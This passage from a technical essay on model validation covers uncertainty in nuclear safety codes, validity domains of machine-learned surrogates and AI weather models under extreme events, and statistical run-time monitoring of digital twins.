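The confidence level applies to the code's outcomes under the assumed input distributions and does not cover every error in the code. Analysts can represent doubt about a correlation by multiplying its result by an uncertain factor, but they cannot sample a process that the code omits. In the CSAU demonstration, TRAC omitted the effect of dissolved nitrogen, so more runs would not have revealed it. If the input ranges are too narrow, the result is also wrong, and more runs only estimate the wrong distribution more precisely. Glaeser and colleagues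 therefore require, as a precondition, that the code be suitable for the scenario.

### Several teams, one accident

From 2004 to 2010, the international exercise BEMUSE tested how much results depend on who does the analysis. Teams first analysed L2-5, a large-break test at the American facility LOFT. The OECD NEA, the nuclear agency that ran the exercise, says LOFT is the only facility with a nuclear core to have hosted such whole-system safety experiments. Ten teams calculated uncertainty bands, nine by sampling inputs and one by extrapolating errors from earlier tests. The teams chose which inputs to treat as uncertain, and the measurements were already available.

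| Quantity | Width of the teams' bands | Bands that missed the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| First temperature peak | 248 to 848°F | 1 of 10 |
| Second temperature peak | 229 to 1,078°F | 1 of 10 |
| Start of injection from the pressurized water tanks | 0.7 to 15.5 seconds | 4 of 10 |
| Time until the whole core had cooled | 10 to more than 78 seconds | 0 of 10 |

The upper bounds, which a regulator would compare with the limit, differed by up to 270°F for the first peak and 360°F for the second. The team that missed the second peak had a low central estimate and a very narrow margin above it. Still, *The BEMUSE Programme* describes the central estimates as significantly less scattered than those in an earlier exercise on the same test.

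In the second half of the exercise, 14 teams analysed a large break at the Zion nuclear plant. Because the LOFT results had varied so much, the organizers supplied common plant data and recommended a list of uncertain inputs with ranges. Even so, the central estimates of the peak temperature ran from 1,673 to 1,927°F, a difference of 254°F, which is five times the shift that US owners must report as significant. The 14 uncertainty bands had only 31°F in common, partly because three teams had left out the uncertainty in the code's physical models.

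Glaeser and colleagues attribute much of the spread to the users. Teams chose different computational cells, code options and input ranges, and some set narrow ranges by judgement with too little experience comparing the code with experiments. Glaeser and colleagues consider the methods mature enough for licensing and think it acceptable that people with different experience obtain different bands. This defends the statistical methods, but a regulator who receives one team's analysis cannot tell how much another team's bound would have differed.

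BEMUSE used sampling to rank inputs by their influence on the result, which Glaeser and colleagues point out requires far less expert time than a PIRT. It did not test whether two expert panels would produce the same ranking table. For the cladding temperature at Zion, the influential inputs included the fuel's conductivity, the pressure in the containment building and the power after shutdown. The last two were not among the seven parameters in the CSAU demonstration for blowdown, although the comparison is loose because the Zion ranking covered the whole accident. Sampling, however, can rank only the inputs that somebody chose to vary.

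### Extrapolating measured accuracy

The University of Pisa developed a rival method that does not require analysts to choose input ranges. Kovtonyuk, Petruzzi and D'Auria (2011), in *Error Sources Considered in the "UMAE Driven" CIAU Methodology*, observe that a plant model can have around 100,000 input parameters, but sampling methods vary only a few tens of them. Their method starts from the differences between code predictions and measurements in whole-system tests. If these errors look random and do not depend on the size of the test rig, analysts apply them to the plant.

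Analysts must build the plant model by the same rules as the rig models and show that the calculated accident at the plant resembles one in a suitable test. The method relies less on judgement than sampling does, but it needs a large set of relevant experiments and does not identify the sources of error. In 2011, only the Pisa group had the necessary database, which covered two codes.

Pisa was the only BEMUSE team to use this approach. Its band for the start of tank injection was 15.5 seconds wide, while the other nine teams' bands were at most 5.1 seconds. Pisa's band included the measurement, which four of the narrower bands missed, but a band that wide gives a designer little information.

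The method depends on the assumption that accuracy does not change with size. Mascari and colleagues report some support for this from codes applied to rigs of different sizes. In the bypass tests, however, TRAC's error changed sign between the small rigs and full scale. Analysts most need the assumption at sizes for which no tests exist, and there they cannot check for such a trend.

### Current guidance and new reactor designs

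The current rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, still requires comparison with experiments and an estimate of the uncertainty. Regulatory Guide 1.157 accepts CSAU but does not require it. The guide also lists models and data that the NRC considers acceptable in general, but each applicant must justify using them for a particular plant. Regulatory Guide 1.203, from 2005, extends the approach to other accidents and covers how developers should build and assess their models, including the effects of scale.

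New reactor designs need new rankings and often new tests. Many of these designs rely on passive cooling, in which differences in density circulate the water without pumps. The driving forces are small, so friction or heat loss that hardly matters in a pumped system can change the outcome. In some designs, the reactor and its containment building also affect each other so strongly that engineers have to test them together. Oregon State University built a rig for one such small reactor and later modified it to represent the NuScale design. Mascari and colleagues recommend full-height rigs for passive systems and call for more data on advanced reactors in the test collections that developers use to validate codes.

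## Validity domains of machine-learned surrogates

The response surfaces in the CSAU demonstration were surrogates, fast models fitted to the outputs of a slow simulation. Many modelers now use neural networks for this purpose and call them emulators.

A surrogate has one domain of validity relative to the simulation it copies and another relative to the world. For conditions $x$, let $s(x)$ be the surrogate's output, $m(x)$ the simulation's and $w(x)$ the real system's. Then

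$$|s(x)-w(x)|\;\le\;|s(x)-m(x)|+|m(x)-w(x)|$$

Suppose a surrogate is within 10°F of a reactor code for all conditions in a set $D_1$, and the code is within 50°F of the plant for all conditions in a set $D_2$. The surrogate is then within 60°F of the plant for conditions that belong to both sets. For any other conditions, at least one of the two errors has no known bound. The errors may partly cancel, but an engineer cannot count on that without comparing the surrogate with the plant.

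Developers can test the first error easily, because they can run the simulation again. *Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions* (Wu, Rebassoo et al., 2025) compared a climate emulator with a physics-based atmosphere model. Changing the sea surface temperature in one patch of ocean at a time produced similar changes in the planet's energy balance in both, with differences in spatial detail.

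AI weather models also have two layers of error. Most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that GenCast, one such model, forecasts lower peak winds for tropical cyclones than ERA5 gives, at lead times of up to several days. ERA5 in turn underestimates the real peak winds, so the errors add, and a test against ERA5 detects only GenCast's error relative to ERA5. A learned world model for an AI system would have the same problem if its developers trained it in simulation.

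### Boundaries drawn from the training inputs

The simplest boundary is the range each input covered in training. Together, these ranges form a box with untested corners, which the convex hull excludes. The hull is the smallest convex region containing all the training points, so a new point is inside if it is a weighted average of them. According to *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024), Courrieu first used the hull as a validity domain for neural networks in 1994.

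The hull can still contain large empty regions. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of training points arranged in a circle, whose hull includes the empty middle.

With many inputs, the hull becomes far too strict. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside it. Suppose there are 1,000 training points with 100 independent standard normal inputs. A new point from the same distribution typically lies about $\sqrt{100}=10$ units from the centre. In the direction of that point, the farthest training point reaches only about 3.2 units, so the new point is outside the hull. Yet all 100 of its inputs lie within their training ranges about 82% of the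 time. The hull test would reject almost every prediction, including the good ones, while the box would accept most of them. Enlarging the hull by a margin is one remedy, but someone has to choose how large the margin should be.

Chemists have a regulatory reason to draw such boundaries. They use statistical models to predict properties such as toxicity from a molecule's structure, and in 2004 the OECD countries agreed on principles for validating these models, one of which calls for a defined domain of applicability. A common way to define it for a linear regression is leverage. If each row of the matrix $X$ describes one training molecule and $x$ describes the new one, the leverage is

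$$h=x^{T}(X^{T}X)^{-1}x$$

Chemists usually treat a prediction as unreliable if the molecule's leverage $h$ exceeds $3p/n$, where $p$ is the number of fitted coefficients and $n$ the number of training molecules.

Suppose a chemist fits a straight line to 12 molecules, six with a descriptor value of −1 and six with a value of +1. The leverage is $(1+x^2)/12$ and the warning level is 0.5, so the rule accepts any value between −2.24 and +2.24. These limits are more than twice as far from the centre as any of the data. The leverage is lowest at zero, where the chemist has no molecules. Leverage measures how uncertain the line is if the true relationship is straight, so it cannot show whether the relationship curves in the gap or beyond the data.

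A density measure can detect the gap. Schultz and colleagues place a small bump on each training point, add the bumps into a density $\rho$, and define the dissimilarity of a new point as

$$d(x)=1-\frac{\rho(x)}{\rho_{\max}}$$

where $\rho_{\max}$ is the highest density at any training point. The value is 0 where the data are densest and exactly 1 where no bump reaches. The middle of a wide circle of points therefore gets a value of 1.

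They tested the measure on four materials datasets and one synthetic dataset, with four types of model. They withheld whole clusters of similar cases to get test cases unlike the training data. They then sorted the predictions into ten groups by $d$ and counted a group as in-domain if its typical error was smaller than the error from always guessing the average. A single cutoff perfectly separated the in-domain groups from the others in 16 of the 20 combinations of dataset and model. However, they chose the cutoffs on the same groups, which they acknowledge can overstate the performance.

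The measure was less reliable for individual predictions. In seven of the 20 combinations, the cutoff with the best score accepted nearly every prediction, so the check had almost no effect. For one model of superconductors, 38% of the accepted predictions were out of domain, but the score, which combines two kinds of classification error, was still 0.77 out of 1.

The measure also works less well when the permitted error is small. On the synthetic data, when Schultz and colleagues cut the permitted error to a quarter of its original value, 97% of the predictions that the check accepted still met it. When they cut it to a hundredth, only 19% did. Performance also fell somewhat with more than about 50 inputs. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions* (2024) describes models of 33 materials properties with this check built in, so a user gets a domain label with each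 new prediction. The label depends on the recorded inputs, so if an unrecorded property matters, like the smoothness of the softball in the falling-ball example, a new case can lie in a region dense with training data and still be unlike those data.

### Boundaries drawn from estimated uncertainty

A Gaussian process is a surrogate that gives a variance with each prediction. It treats the unknown function as a random draw from a family of curves. In the common squared-exponential version with a prior variance of 1, the correlation between the function's values at two points a distance $r$ apart is

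$$k(r)=e^{-r^2/(2\ell^2)}$$

The length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the function varies. After one exact data point, the variance at distance $r$ is

$$1-k(r)^2=1-e^{-r^2/\ell^2}$$

At one length scale from the data point, the variance is $1-e^{-1}=0.63$. If the modeler sets the length scale to twice its correct value, the formula gives $1-e^{-1/4}=0.22$ at the same place.

| Distance from the data point, in true length scales | Variance with the correct length scale | Variance with twice the length scale |
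|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

The wrong length scale also distorts the prediction. At a distance of one true length scale, the average squared error rises to 0.71, more than three times the stated variance, and the 95% interval contains the true value only about 73% of the time.

A modeler who assumes twice the true length scale and accepts variances up to 0.25 would extend the domain to 1.07 true length scales from the data, when it should end at about 0.54. With ten inputs, doubling the radius multiplies the volume of the declared domain by 1,024. The variance would not reveal the error, because its formula uses the distance to the data and not the measured values. With more data, modelers can estimate the length scale from the outputs, but the estimate will be too long for any unsampled region where the function varies faster.

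Modelers who use neural networks often train several from different random starting weights and treat disagreement between them as a sign of error. The networks share their training data and usually their design, so they can all make the same mistake. Modelers also need to calibrate the size of the disagreement against held-out cases. When Schultz and colleagues skipped this calibration for one model, its error estimates were worse than a naive baseline in all ten groups, even close to the training data.

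Conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee. The modeler sets aside, for example, 99 cases, calculates the surrogate's error on each and uses the 95th smallest error as the half-width of every future interval. If a new case is exchangeable with those 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally probable, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The error therefore has a 95% chance of being no larger than the half-width.

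*Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025) describes such bounds as distribution-free, meaning that they do not depend on the shape of the error distribution. They do depend on exchangeability, so if the surrogate is used in a new regime, the errors can grow while the intervals keep the same width. An engineer whose surrogate runs alongside a real machine can at least compare predictions with sensor readings, which a designer does not have.

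Even when exchangeability holds, the 95% coverage is an average over all cases. Chalumeau and colleagues note that tropical cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. A surrogate's intervals could miss the true value at all of those points and still contain it at 95% of grid points worldwide.

### A weather model without strong storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong cyclones from the training data of the AI weather model FourCastNet to test what happens outside the training range. They made five training sets from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, trained five networks on each, and tested the 25 networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the strongest class. A storm's central pressure falls as it strengthens. In ERA5, Category 5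 corresponds to pressures below about 970 hectopascals (hPa), and pressures below 988 hPa correspond roughly to Category 3 and above.

| Training set | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| Random | A quarter of the data at random, but no strong tropical cyclones | About as good as the full set |
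| No strong cyclones | The quarter of the data with tropical pressures below 988 hPa | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| None in the western Pacific | The same, for that basin only | Storms there intensify, many well past 970 hPa |
| None in the North Atlantic | The same, for that basin only | Storms there intensify, though less accurately than with the full set |

For Hurricane Lee in 2023, Sun and colleagues made 255 forecasts per training set by running the five networks from 51 slightly different starting states. With the full and random sets, almost all forecasts reached Category 5. When the training data contained no strong cyclones, every forecast had Lee weakening at first, and the pressure stayed above 980 hPa for five days. Because these forecasts were all wrong in the same way, their spread did not indicate the error.

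The usual accuracy scores did not reveal the problem either. Networks trained without strong cyclones scored about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather, weaker storms and even the tracks of the Category 5 storms.

A simple domain check would probably have failed too. A global range check on pressure would have accepted Lee, because the training data still included storms outside the tropics, which often have pressures below 988 hPa. A hull test would have rejected the weather on any day, because the full training set has about 54,000 snapshots, each with about 20 million numbers, and *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) shows that the hull is useless when the dimensions outnumber the data points.

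The low-pressure storms outside the tropics did not help the networks, probably because temperature contrasts between air masses drive those storms, whereas heat released by condensing water drives tropical cyclones. Strong cyclones in another tropical basin did help. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, networks trained without any strong cyclones from that basin did about as well as those trained on the full set. So for this model, the validity domain depends more on the physical mechanism than on the location or the range of any one variable.

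### Records and unfair tests

Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet and only cyclones, and they describe the extension to other models and extremes as speculation. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) seemed to support that extension. It compared AI models that issue a single forecast with a physics-based model, and the AI models underestimated record heat, cold and wind by larger margins as the records became more extreme.

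Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, object that this pattern can arise even with an ideal forecast. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38, 40 or 42°C. The best single forecast is 40°C, but it will be 2 degrees too low on every day that reaches 42°C. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) also finds that physics-based models typically rank higher when the score counts only extremes that occurred, while AI models generally rank higher when it penalizes false alarms more than misses. The objection does not explain the result for Hurricane Lee, because Sun and colleagues tested all their networks on the same storms and varied only the training data.

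Van Velthoven and colleagues instead tested four AI systems that produce a range of possible forecasts. In two-day forecasts of heat beyond the local record, the AI systems' errors were 18 to 34% smaller than those of the leading physics-based ensemble. For heat two local standard deviations beyond the record, their errors were 55 to 62% smaller.

This larger advantage rests on only 28 readings that hot, and it comes mainly from false alarms by the physics-based ensemble, which predicted such heat about eight times too often. On those 28 readings, WeatherNext 2, one of the AI systems, did 18% worse than the ensemble. For cold, all four AI systems did better than the ensemble on the extremes that occurred. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) also found AI systems better on record heat in every region, and confirmed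 this with weather station measurements, which test the forecasts against direct observations instead of a reconstruction of the weather.

These results show that a local record is not necessarily outside a model's domain. As Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, a model trained on the whole globe may have seen similar conditions elsewhere. Chalumeau and colleagues report similarly mixed results for cyclones. The AI system FGN located about 90% of the 41 storms they could score in 2025 more accurately than the physics-based ensemble did, but the winds it predicted were still too weak. These systems were trained on data that included strong storms, so their success does not contradict the experiment in which Sun and colleagues removed such storms from the training data.

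### Other shifts in conditions

Climate emulators have to extrapolate because their users want to know about climates that have not happened. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, use the seasons as a substitute for these future climates. They trained 336 models, each on a single season of simulated climate data, and tested each on the other three. Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so they divided each model's error by that of a model trained on the test season. Across regions and model designs, this ratio tended to rise with the statistical distance between the training and test seasons' inputs. Distance was therefore a useful guide to relative error on average, although for some outputs a model trained on another season did better than one trained on the test season.

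One study tested whether seasons can stand in for climate change by training up to 200 small networks to predict rainfall from ERA5 data. Networks that did better when moved from the cool season to the warm one also did better when moved from the 1980s to the 2020s, but only in three of four regions.

Surrogates that solve differential equations show a similar but less regular pattern. The 2025 review of neural operators, which are networks that map one function to another, gives typical errors of 1 to 2% inside the hull of the training parameters and 10 to 20% outside. In *One Operator to Rule Them All?* (2026), the error grows smoothly as the values at the boundary of the simulated region move away from the training range. *In-Context Learning for Multi-Fidelity Multiscale Model Closure and Cross-Operator Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reports an error of 3.66% inside the training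 range of one parameter, and the error rises only moderately when the parameter is up to 10% beyond either end. In *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots* (2026), accuracy for flexible robot arms improved slightly just outside the training range, then fell farther out.

A range check can also test the wrong property of the input. The input to a neural operator may be a whole function, such as the force along a beam. Two such functions can have the same average and maximum even if one varies much more rapidly. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition* (2026) warns that an operator that scores extremely well on familiar inputs may fail catastrophically when a new input is concentrated at frequencies the training data barely covered.

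### Whether physical laws widen the domain

Modelers can add physics to a surrogate by penalizing it during training whenever its output violates an equation. The penalty applies only to the conditions used in training, so it offers little protection elsewhere. *Striding Across Reynolds Numbers* (2026) notes that such physics-informed methods mainly target interpolation, and the 2025 review finds that physics-informed networks essentially cannot extrapolate to new parameters without retraining.

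Sun and colleagues also doubt that a missing physical law explains their result. In a real cyclone, the pressure gradient balances the forces due to the wind's rotation. Within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre, FourCastNet's forecasts violated this balance about equally whether or not the training data included strong cyclones. The networks trained with strong cyclones still predicted the storms fairly well, so enforcing the balance might not have helped the networks trained without them.

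Another approach is to keep the physical equations and learn only the rest. NeuralGCM solves the equations for large-scale air motion and uses a neural network for processes such as clouds and rain. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) tests it with oceans uniformly warmed by 2 and 4 degrees. In most regions, sea surface temperatures rarely vary by more than 2 degrees from year to year, so 4 degrees of warming is outside the range of the model's training data. The table compares the average of the two experiments with physics-based models under 4 degrees of warming.

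| Change per degree of ocean warming | Physics-based models | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|
| Air temperature near the surface | +1.05 degrees | +0.86 degrees |
| Precipitation | +3.4% | +4.1% |
| Northern jet stream | 0.38° of latitude towards the pole | No significant shift |
| Southern jet stream | 0.38° of latitude towards the pole | 0.64° of latitude towards the equator |

NeuralGCM's global averages are fairly close, but its southern jet stream moves the wrong way. The model also fails to weaken the tropical circulation, a failure Chen and colleagues attribute to its learned treatment of convection. It cools the tropical stratosphere too much, probably because it learned a historical correlation. The real cooling came mainly from carbon dioxide and ozone, which are not inputs to the model. The built-in equations seem to have widened the domain of validity for some quantities, but not for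 those that depend on the learned parts or on missing inputs.

Nobody has observed an Earth with oceans 4 degrees warmer, so Chen and colleagues could compare NeuralGCM only with other models. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test* (2026) tests an ocean emulator on a simulated climate from the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago. It argues that standard accuracy scores are not enough outside the training conditions, and that modelers also have to show that the emulator's dynamics remain physically consistent there.

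Stanley-Clamp and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by building physical structure into a model. They trained several models on data from June to August to predict the radiation reaching the surface. A physical formula with 38 adjustable parameters was the least accurate in those months, but its accuracy fell the least in other seasons. Ordinary neural networks did well in the training season and much worse in the others. A third design, which used separate networks for clear and cloudy skies and gave each only the relevant inputs, fell between the two on both measures. Even if the physical formula's error changes little between seasons, it might be too large in all of them for a user with a tight tolerance.

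## Checking at run time that a digital twin still holds

A digital twin is a model that runs alongside a particular physical system, such as a crane or an engine, and that engineers update with data from that system. Its users can compare each prediction with what happens soon afterwards.

Digital twins need validity checks at run time because a domain of validity fixed at design time goes out of date. Parts wear, technicians replace them, and the surroundings change over years of use. Mertens and Denil (2025), in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, give the example of a port crane. Worn bearings slow its cart, and a rope that slips on its drum changes how the container swings. Both can happen while every input stays inside its declared range. The National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), a chapter of a US report on research needs,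 adds changes in the sensors, the data sources and the decisions that people base on the twin. A system may also enter states far from those its developers first considered.

Engineers can monitor a twin by checking that current conditions lie inside the declared ranges and by comparing the twin's predictions with measurements.

### Range checks

Van Mierlo and colleagues propose using a validity frame, the stored record of a model's limits, as a run-time monitor. In their resistor example, the monitor would read the voltage and warn when it leaves the valid range. The 48.1-volt limit holds only at 50°C, so the monitor also needs a thermometer. In general, it needs a sensor for every influencing factor.

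Sensor noise makes it harder to tell when the system has reached the limit of the valid range. Suppose the voltmeter's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 volts. If the true voltage is exactly at the 48.1-volt limit, the reading will be below the limit half the time. To catch that voltage 95% of the time, the engineer has to set the alarm at 47.3 volts, which gives up part of the valid range.

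Software can apply a range check to a planned action before anyone carries it out, but the check cannot detect wear. If the 250-ohm resistor's resistance rises by 2% with age, the current at 40 volts falls by about 0.003 amperes, which is three times the tolerance used to set the 48.1-volt limit. The range check still passes because 40 volts is below that limit.

### Switching between models

Range checks can also select a model during operation. In Biglari and Denil's 2023 lane-change study, the turn signal of the car ahead determines whether the software needs the full simulation of every car or can use one of two models that require less computation. Both of these models assume that the other cars stay in their lanes. One assumes constant acceleration, and the other, which requires the least computation, assumes constant speed.

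If there is no signal, the software has to choose between the models that need little computing time. Leaving out an acceleration $a$ causes a position error of $\tfrac12|a|t^2$ after $t$ seconds. For a prediction two seconds ahead with a tolerance of 1 metre, the constant-speed model is therefore good enough for accelerations up to 0.5 metres per second squared. Biglari and Denil instead accept it whenever both models lead to the same manoeuvre. Running both models to check this would save no computing time, so they rely on an earlier analysis that maps where the swap is allowed. Their later method of searching for the boundary between decisions could also supply such a map.

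They organized the frames as a decision tree because a computer can follow one path through a tree faster than it can search a graph of every model and its links. The software also discards any option that would miss its deadline.

Biglari and Denil reason that simpler models should need less computation, but they do not measure the saving or how often the software picks an unsuitable model. Their main lessons are about preparing the switch. They converted the graph into a tree by hand, which was possible because they understood their small system completely. The best order of questions depends on which situations occur most often, which engineers have to learn from the system in operation. Frames are also hard to rank when one model covers more speeds and another covers more distances. Each additional model takes effort to build, so engineers need to decide which situations justify one.

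A frame could also include traffic, road and weather conditions. Even the turn signal is an imperfect guide, because if a driver changes lanes without signalling, the models that need less computation become invalid but the range check still passes.

### Comparing predictions with measurements

The residual is the measured value minus the predicted one. Suppose a twin predicts 80.00°C for a bearing and the thermometer reads 81.25°C. Whether a residual of 1.25°C is suspicious depends on the expected noise. If the thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3°C and the twin's prediction has an independent uncertainty of 0.4°C, the residual should have a standard deviation of

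$$\sqrt{0.3^2+0.4^2}=0.5\ ^\circ\mathrm{C}$$

The residual is therefore 2.5 standard deviations, and its square is 6.25. If the twin is valid and the noise is normally distributed, this square follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. Since 6.25 is above 3.84, the monitor raises an alarm.

With several sensors, the residuals form a vector $r$ with an expected covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the test uses

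$$d^2=r^{T}\Sigma^{-1}r$$

According to *A Tutorial to Multirate Extended Kalman Filter Design* (2025), on monitoring biogas plants, $d^2$ should follow a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per measured signal. For two sensors, the 5% threshold is 5.99. The covariance matters because neighbouring sensors usually err in the same direction. If their residuals have a correlation of 0.8 and both are 1.5 standard deviations too high, $d^2$ is only 2.5. If one is 1.5 too high and the other 1.5 too low, $d^2$ is 22.5, although neither residual would cause an alarm on its own.

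Like other significance tests, this one does not account for the user's tolerance, so it can pass a twin that is too inaccurate and reject one whose error is harmless. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, point out that an alarm does not show that the model has become inadequate for its task. They add that a model's average error may be only weakly related to the performance of the controller that uses it, so a single threshold is hard to justify.

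### False alarms and delay

At the 5% threshold, a valid twin fails one check in 20. With one independent check per second, it raises $0.05\times3{,}600=180$ false alarms an hour. To cut this to one a day, the engineer has to raise the threshold from 3.84 to about 19.2, or 4.4 standard deviations, and small errors then go unnoticed for much longer.

A cumulative-sum test is better at detecting small, lasting errors because it adds up deviations in the same direction. With $z_t$ for the residual at time $t$ in standard deviations, the monitor calculates

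$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+z_t-k)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ passes a threshold. A second sum, with the sign of $z_t$ reversed, catches errors in the other direction. The allowance $k$ pulls the sum back towards zero while the twin is valid. If the twin starts to err by one standard deviation and $k$ is 0.5, the sum grows by about 0.5 a second and passes a threshold of 10.2 after about 20 seconds.

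The table gives the average delay before an alarm when residuals are independent, normally distributed and arrive once per second. The cumulative-sum test uses the values just given.

| Constant error, in standard deviations | Single readings, 180 false alarms an hour | Single readings, one false alarm a day | Cumulative sum, one false alarm a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 seconds | 5.4 hours | 2 minutes |
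| 1 | 6 seconds | 47 minutes | 21 seconds |
| 2.5 | 1.4 seconds | 34 seconds | 6 seconds |

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), which applies a cumulative-sum test to networks of software agents, gives the general rule that the detection delay grows at most linearly with the threshold. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer much faster than it lengthens the delay. In the example, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 5 seconds to the delay in detecting an error of one standard deviation. *OpenTwin* (2026), on twins of mobile phone networks, uses a related test that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Its delay grows only logarithmically as that limit is tightened, provided the readings after the change are independent.

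Real residuals are seldom independent. A draught, for example, can disturb a thermometer for many readings in a row. If each residual has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the cumulative-sum test in the table will raise a false alarm every few minutes instead of once a day. Averaging the readings in batches reduces the problem, but Chen and colleagues caution that it can also hide the first signs of a lasting change.

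Engineers can avoid assuming a particular noise distribution by setting the threshold from residuals recorded while the twin was working well. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) does this with conformal prediction, so the limit on false alarms holds only if new residuals are exchangeable with the recorded ones. Seasonal changes in foot traffic violate that condition, so the system keeps adjusting the threshold in response to its observed error rate. However, such a threshold may also adjust to a fault that grows slowly. A twin that keeps re-estimating its parameters has a similar weakness. For example, its estimated friction coefficient can rise to compensate for a worn bearing, which keeps the residuals small. Engineers can catch this by monitoring the coefficient too.

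### Results from a laboratory crane

Mertens and Denil tested run-time validation on a miniature crane about 70 centimetres wide, whose digital twin consists of equations of motion. They treated each routine move of the container as a validation experiment and compared the measured and simulated motion using five metrics. They set each metric's alarm threshold at its largest value in 10 normal moves. If normal moves vary only at random, the next one has a 1-in-11 chance of exceeding that value. A crane making 22 moves an hour would then average two false alarms an hour from a single metric.

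They first tried to imitate worn bearings by tightening screws on the cart, but could not return the screws exactly to their original position. Instead, they raised the top speed in the model by 2 to 20%, so the real crane was slower than its twin predicted, and made 10 moves at each setting. The table shows the smallest deviation each measure detected.

| Measure of disagreement | Cart position | Cart speed | Swing angle |
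|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Average relative error | 2% | 5% | Unreliable |
| Largest relative error | Not detected | Large deviations only | Large deviations only |
| Mean distance, scaled by the spread of repeated simulations | 10% | 10% | Unreliable below 20% |
| Total distance, scaled the same way | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |

Simulations with the wrong rope length had suggested that all five measures would work. Real measurements are noisier, and raising the model's top speed also changed the route the software planned, which may have required different thresholds. Mertens and Denil suggest taking a majority vote among measures or quantities. But a wrong rope length affects only the swing angle, so a vote among position, speed and angle would miss it.

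Ten moves per setting are also too few to establish a high detection rate. Even if a measure raised an alarm on all 10, its true detection rate could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence.

There is even less evidence from working installations. *Verification of Digital Twins using Classical and Statistical Model Checking* (2025) cites interviews in which 13 of 19 practitioners validated their twins by comparing them with the actual system. Chen and colleagues found limited evidence in earlier reviews on how to automate such validation during operation. The full US report, the National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), calls for research on continual validation and on predictions that require extrapolation. It also recommends that federal agencies make verification, validation and uncertainty estimates an integral part of new digital twin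 programs. It does not settle how much automated online checks can do.

### Finding the cause of an alarm

A large residual shows only that prediction and measurement disagree. The machine or the sensor may be faulty, or the model may be invalid under the current conditions. Van Mierlo and colleagues add that the simulation's solver settings may be wrong. Mertens and Denil mention an incubator whose monitor detects that someone has left the lid open. The heater and thermometer may be working correctly, but the twin's model assumes that the lid is closed. The monitor for their own crane could not attribute a disturbance to a gust of wind, and they describe the model as valid in an indoor laboratory but not in a harbour.

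Extra sensors help identify a faulty one. If two independent thermometers agree but differ from the twin, the sensors are probably working. Physical laws provide another check. The pedestrian twin tests whether the measurements obey conservation of people. If the counters around a square record 100 people entering and 60 leaving while the number inside rises by only 10, at least one count is wrong, whatever the twin predicted.

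It is harder to tell a faulty machine from an invalid model. The model is the likely cause if the alarm coincides with an influencing factor leaving its declared range, or if the same residual appears on every machine of that type in hot weather. If the residual appears on only one machine, that machine is probably at fault. Engineers can also repeat the validation experiment described in the validity frame, under the original conditions. If the results differ, the machine has changed. Such experiments usually have to wait for scheduled downtime, which is already filled with maintenance.

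*SPECTRA* (2026), a twin for detecting structural damage, raises an alarm only when the measured response departs from the prediction for a healthy structure, the data also look unfamiliar, and both conditions persist over several time windows. In test cases where only the operating conditions changed, the data could look unfamiliar without setting off the alarm. This works only while the twin correctly predicts the healthy structure's response under the new conditions; otherwise, the invalid model's errors will look like damage.

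Chen and colleagues describe a method that measures how strongly new data conflict with each of a model's parameters, which can show an engineer where to look. But they note that a wrong parameter, missing physics and a badly fitted neural network can each produce the same residual, and operational data alone may not distinguish them.

### Unmeasured quantities and untried actions

A twin can match its sensors and still be wrong about quantities they don't measure. Consider an electric motor whose winding gives off 100 watts of heat, with a thermometer on the casing. The casing is 30°C hotter than the air, and the winding is 20°C hotter than the casing. If the insulation between them deteriorates and its thermal resistance doubles, the winding becomes 40°C hotter than the casing. The same 100 watts still leave through the casing, so its temperature is unchanged once temperatures settle. The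 twin's prediction for the casing still matches the thermometer, so the residual is zero, but its estimate for the winding is 20°C too low.

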